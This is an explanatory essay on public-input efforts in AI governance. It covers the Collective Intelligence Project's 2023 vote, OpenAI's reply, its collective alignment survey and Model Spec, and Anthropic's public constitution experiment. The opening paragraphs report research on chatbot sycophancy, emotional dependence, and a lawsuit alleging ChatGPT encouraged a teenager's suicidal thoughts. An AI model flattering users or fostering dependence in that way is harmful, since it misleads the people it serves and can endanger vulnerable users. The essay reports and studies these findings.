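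Experiments also provide evidence that sycophancy is harmful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice higher than non-sycophantic advice. A public vote is a poor way to identify this problem if people enjoy flattery and don't notice its effects on them.

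OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. It is less clear whether attachment harms them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people, found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

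The most serious claims are allegations in a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. A lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death, but the experiments on sycophancy and OpenAI's withdrawal of its model are enough to show that the low ranking in 2023 didn't mean the risk was low.

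CIP had asked participants what they wanted to make sure of, not what would go wrong, and in June 2023 few of them could have known anyone who had a chatbot as a partner. By early 2026, 48% of Americans in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to be bad for mental health and well-being, and 17% expected it to be good. The attachment statement might well score higher in a new vote. CIP probably wrote the sycophancy statement, since it begins with "The language model", like the seed statement about pretending to be human. If so, the organisers had thought of a risk that participants did not prioritise.

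## What OpenAI did with the results

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) set out to learn which tests AI developers should build first, but only one of its six recommendations was for a test. Most were for companies to disclose or explain more. CIP explained that people's top concerns "tended to go beyond the scope of evaluations" and had more to do with governance.

| Recommendation | What CIP wanted | Evidence it gave |
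|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor effects after release | Published plans for tracking how people use a model and what harm follows | The findings on regulation and governance, and the statements ranked 22nd and 33rd |
| 2. Create evaluations for overreliance | Tests of how readily users accept a chatbot's errors, and long-term studies of their skills | The top statement and the roundtable |
| 3. Show that companies enforce their usage policies | Total figures on misuse and penalties, like those YouTube publishes | Worries about misuse and support for regulation |
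| 4. Share data on real-world uses | A percentage breakdown of uses, for researchers and governments | All four findings, but no particular statement |
| 5. Invest in literacy | Plain explanations of how chatbots work, including in the product itself | The top statement and the roundtable |
| 6. Create forums for public input | Continuing consultations tied to actual decisions | The roundtable and the exercise as a whole |

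CIP wanted companies to prove that they enforced their own rules, because the public had little evidence that they did. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited use in high-risk government decisions, including in criminal justice, but judges in six countries had already used ChatGPT to write rulings. For literacy, CIP listed five facts that every chatbot user should know. One was that a chatbot won't remember what someone said on a previous day. This is no longer true of ChatGPT, so such a list needs regular updating.

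CIP had to turn the ranked statements into these requests. In the July 2023 talk with OpenAI, Huang had said people might not trust CIP to translate public input into policy recommendations, because that is "an interpretation that we make". Her answer was to set out the method in advance and publish almost everything. CIP did state which findings each recommendation rests on, and it asked the six roundtable participants for feedback on the recommendations.

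Some recommendations needed much more interpretation than others. The 33rd-ranked statement, that models should be checked after their release as well as before, is nearly the same as Recommendation 1. It also sounds like a seed statement, in which case participants were endorsing CIP's own idea. The request that researchers measure automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions, is further from the statement behind it, the top-ranked one on understanding and overreliance.

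The largest gap concerns regulation. Participants ranked "sufficient regulations" second out of 136, but none of the six recommendations asks a government to pass a law. A reasonable explanation is that CIP was addressing OpenAI, which can't legislate, and that CIP saw the recommendations as complementing government efforts such as the White House's executive order on AI. Even so, CIP used votes for regulation to support requests for voluntary action by companies.

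### OpenAI's reply

CIP printed OpenAI's two-paragraph response at the end of its report. OpenAI agreed that there was "a need for more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation" of overreliance, but didn't say who would do this or when. It pointed to existing work, including a discussion of overreliance in its published account of GPT-4's risks, blog posts about AI literacy, a network of outside experts who probe its models for flaws, and a grant programme on public input. It didn't mention enforcement of its usage policies. At the end, it committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations", though Democracy Technologies noted that it outlined no specific steps.

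OpenAI had agreed only to consider the results and respond, so this was enough to keep its word. It was less than Ahmad had suggested in July, when she said OpenAI could deliberate in public, "talking about why we don't do something or why we do do something". OpenAI gave no such reasons, so readers can't tell whether it had rejected the idea of publishing enforcement figures or hadn't got to it.

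### The grants and the 2025 survey

OpenAI announced its larger effort on public input, the Democratic Inputs to AI grants, in May 2023, a month before CIP's vote, so the results can't have prompted it. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to build and test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, which suggests that a single two-week vote is an unreliable basis for long-term plans.

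In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to collect public input and use it to shape its models. Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, called the grants the team's "launching off point" in a recorded talk, OpenAI Forum's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He mentioned CIP's alignment assemblies only in passing, as one example of democratic AI governance. The announcement doesn't mention the 2023 assembly, and neither do OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 posts on the team's survey and the rules it informed.

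Those rules are the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the pilots weren't yet representative but had already influenced some changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt that followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third were in the US, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then compared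 the model's rankings with people's, rather than having people comment on the Spec directly.

The two agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, a random ranking would have scored 50%. The figure may also overstate the Spec's contribution to the agreement because, as OpenAI acknowledged, earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

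A researcher and a reasoning model each turned disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the post, one accepted change clarified that OpenAI's models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or politician, as long as it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.

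Many participants wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI turned down because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

The survey had a modest effect on the rules, but OpenAI didn't check with participants that its final proposals matched what they had meant. Still, its reason for refusing tailored political content is hard to dismiss, because people who judge one answer at a time are unlikely to consider what happens when a campaign generates a million of them.

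OpenAI still has the final say in 2026. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal for the industry, where a small number of people typically make the consequential design choices. OpenAI describes collective alignment as one of its public feedback mechanisms. It has also released CoVal, a dataset of criteria that members of the public wrote for judging chatbot answers, with a warning that the criteria represent the participants and not the company.

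### Monitoring, overreliance, enforcement and usage

The survey was about how a chatbot should answer, so it is mainly relevant to Recommendation 6, which is about forums for public input. OpenAI's record on the more practical recommendations is mixed.

Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring use of the models after release. CIP had asked for monitoring after release, but in addition to testing before it. The change also makes Recommendation 3 more important, because terms of service only protect people if the company enforces them.

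Overreliance was the one problem that OpenAI had agreed needed better evaluation. Yet in spring 2025 OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, which can encourage people to accept a chatbot's answers uncritically. That October, it published its estimate of how many users showed signs of emotional attachment and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. By March 2026, it listed sycophancy among the behaviours it assessed. These tests cover part of what CIP wanted, but CIP was at least as worried about people who stop making their own decisions or consulting other sources.

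OpenAI has also published periodic reports on accounts it banned for malicious use, and in September 2025 it released a study of what people use ChatGPT for. The study is close to what CIP meant by sharing usage data. The ban reports mostly describe individual cases, while CIP wanted overall figures.

OpenAI took these steps after the assembly, which is weak evidence that the assembly caused them. The failed GPT-4o update and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death gave OpenAI much more pressing reasons to study sycophancy and emotional reliance.

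### How much power OpenAI gave up

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power a "unilateral authority" has handed to a democratic process. Such an authority, for example a company, can make a decision without anyone else's approval. The table applies the first four levels to CIP's ranking.

| Level | Who decides | What it would have meant here |
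|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | OpenAI chooses its own evaluations |
| L1 | The company, after a public process informs it | OpenAI reads the ranking and responds as it likes |
| L2 | The public process, unless the company amends or vetoes the decision under rules set in advance | OpenAI builds tests for the top five concerns, unless one meets grounds for refusal that it set before the vote |
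| L3 | The public process, with no veto over decisions that are feasible and within its remit | OpenAI builds all five |

At L4, the company also commits to start a binding process whenever a given condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model. At L5, democratic bodies decide when and how to use these processes.

CIP's assembly fits L1 because OpenAI received recommendations, interpreted them itself, and had set no criteria for accepting or rejecting them. Ovadya and colleagues don't rate the assembly themselves, so this rating is an application of their definitions. The fit isn't perfect, because at L1 the company chooses the question, whereas CIP chose this one after discussing it with OpenAI. One could also argue for L0, since OpenAI never named a decision that the results had informed. The 2025 survey also fits L1, and there is clearer evidence that its input changed something.

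A higher level wouldn't necessarily have been better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up can bind a company to a bad decision if the process has weaknesses, such as uninformed participants. More basically, CIP's ranking didn't meet the L2 requirement that a process produce something the company can implement directly, because "help (not hurt) people" doesn't specify a test.

In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, people's input shaped a model more directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. CIP and Anthropic recruited only people who were somewhat familiar with generative AI. They ran the vote on Polis, a platform that groups participants who vote similarly.

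The researchers chose among the 275 statements left after moderation by estimating the share of each of the two groups that agreed with a statement and multiplying the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72. The cutoff was 0.723, which gave the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. This method favours statements that both groups like, whereas CIP's ranking for OpenAI ignored groups.

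Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, and performed about as well as the other at maths and language. The researchers didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

Anthropic didn't release the model trained on the public's constitution, though Ovadya and colleagues report that it used one of the constitution's clauses to train a model it did release. They say the experiment "arguably" moved Anthropic from L0 to L1, and would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its rules for accepting the public's principles in advance. The public therefore had no more formal power over Anthropic than over OpenAI, but anyone can compare the public's constitution with how the resulting model behaved.

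### Criticisms and replies

Nearly all of CIP's participants voted alone, and Democracy Technologies noted that the alignment assemblies didn't meet the usual standards for deliberative processes such as citizens' assemblies. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Common Ground, put people into video calls in groups of three or four because it believed that discussing a proposal produces different results from voting on it in private.

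A small focus group that Moats and Ganguly ran with teachers in India shows what discussion can add. Moats and Ganguly had expected cultural bias in ChatGPT to be the main problem. One teacher worried instead that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes for schools across the country, students would learn to predict the questions. CIP's participants could submit a concern like this, but nobody could ask them to explain it.

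CIP defends the process by saying it was running pilots. "We could have spent ten years trying to design a perfect process", Siddarth told Democracy Technologies, but CIP wanted to show what was possible and improve on it later. This is a good defence of a first attempt, since many of the faults in the 2023 vote would have been hard to find without running it, but it is weaker if later processes repeat them. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants again gave their judgements individually, and OpenAI conceded that participants needed more context and more time to deliberate.

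Moats and Ganguly identify six assumptions behind OpenAI's grant programme, some of which apply to CIP's vote. CIP assumed that participants should be statistically representative, used a method that could handle large numbers of people, and relied mainly on one form of participation. But it didn't focus on a single model or require consensus, and it asked people what they wanted to make sure of, which let them raise problems as well as abstract principles for a chatbot to follow.

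A more serious criticism is that OpenAI decided what to do with the results. Moats and Ganguly found that many of the grant teams thought OpenAI wasn't very interested in their findings, and some suspected it already had a plan, though the teams also said that OpenAI hadn't tried to steer their work.

In July 2023, Ahmad had given OpenAI's case for caution. She said building public input into a model, especially in training, could have unintended consequences for the many people who use it, and that OpenAI still had to work out how to weigh the public's views against experts'. She accepted that moving slowly could reduce legitimacy, which depends partly on acting on the results. Her argument is strong for changes to training but much weaker for most of CIP's recommendations, since publishing enforcement figures or a breakdown of uses wouldn't change how ChatGPT behaves for anyone.

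Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving the whole matter to governments, as some critics would prefer. They say regulation is crucial but insufficient, because companies know more about their systems, can act faster than legislators, and operate across borders. They add that governments can also be undemocratic. In its call for grant applications, OpenAI likewise described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation.

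Moats and Ganguly worry that company-run participation could still become a smokescreen that prevents meaningful regulation. One of Lee's arguments for democratic governance gives some support to this worry. He told the OpenAI Forum that if models were more in line with what people want, legislators would be less likely to be forced into "more severe action". He may have meant only that better-behaved models would need less regulation. But CIP's participants wanted regulation, so they would have little reason to welcome a consultation that delayed it.
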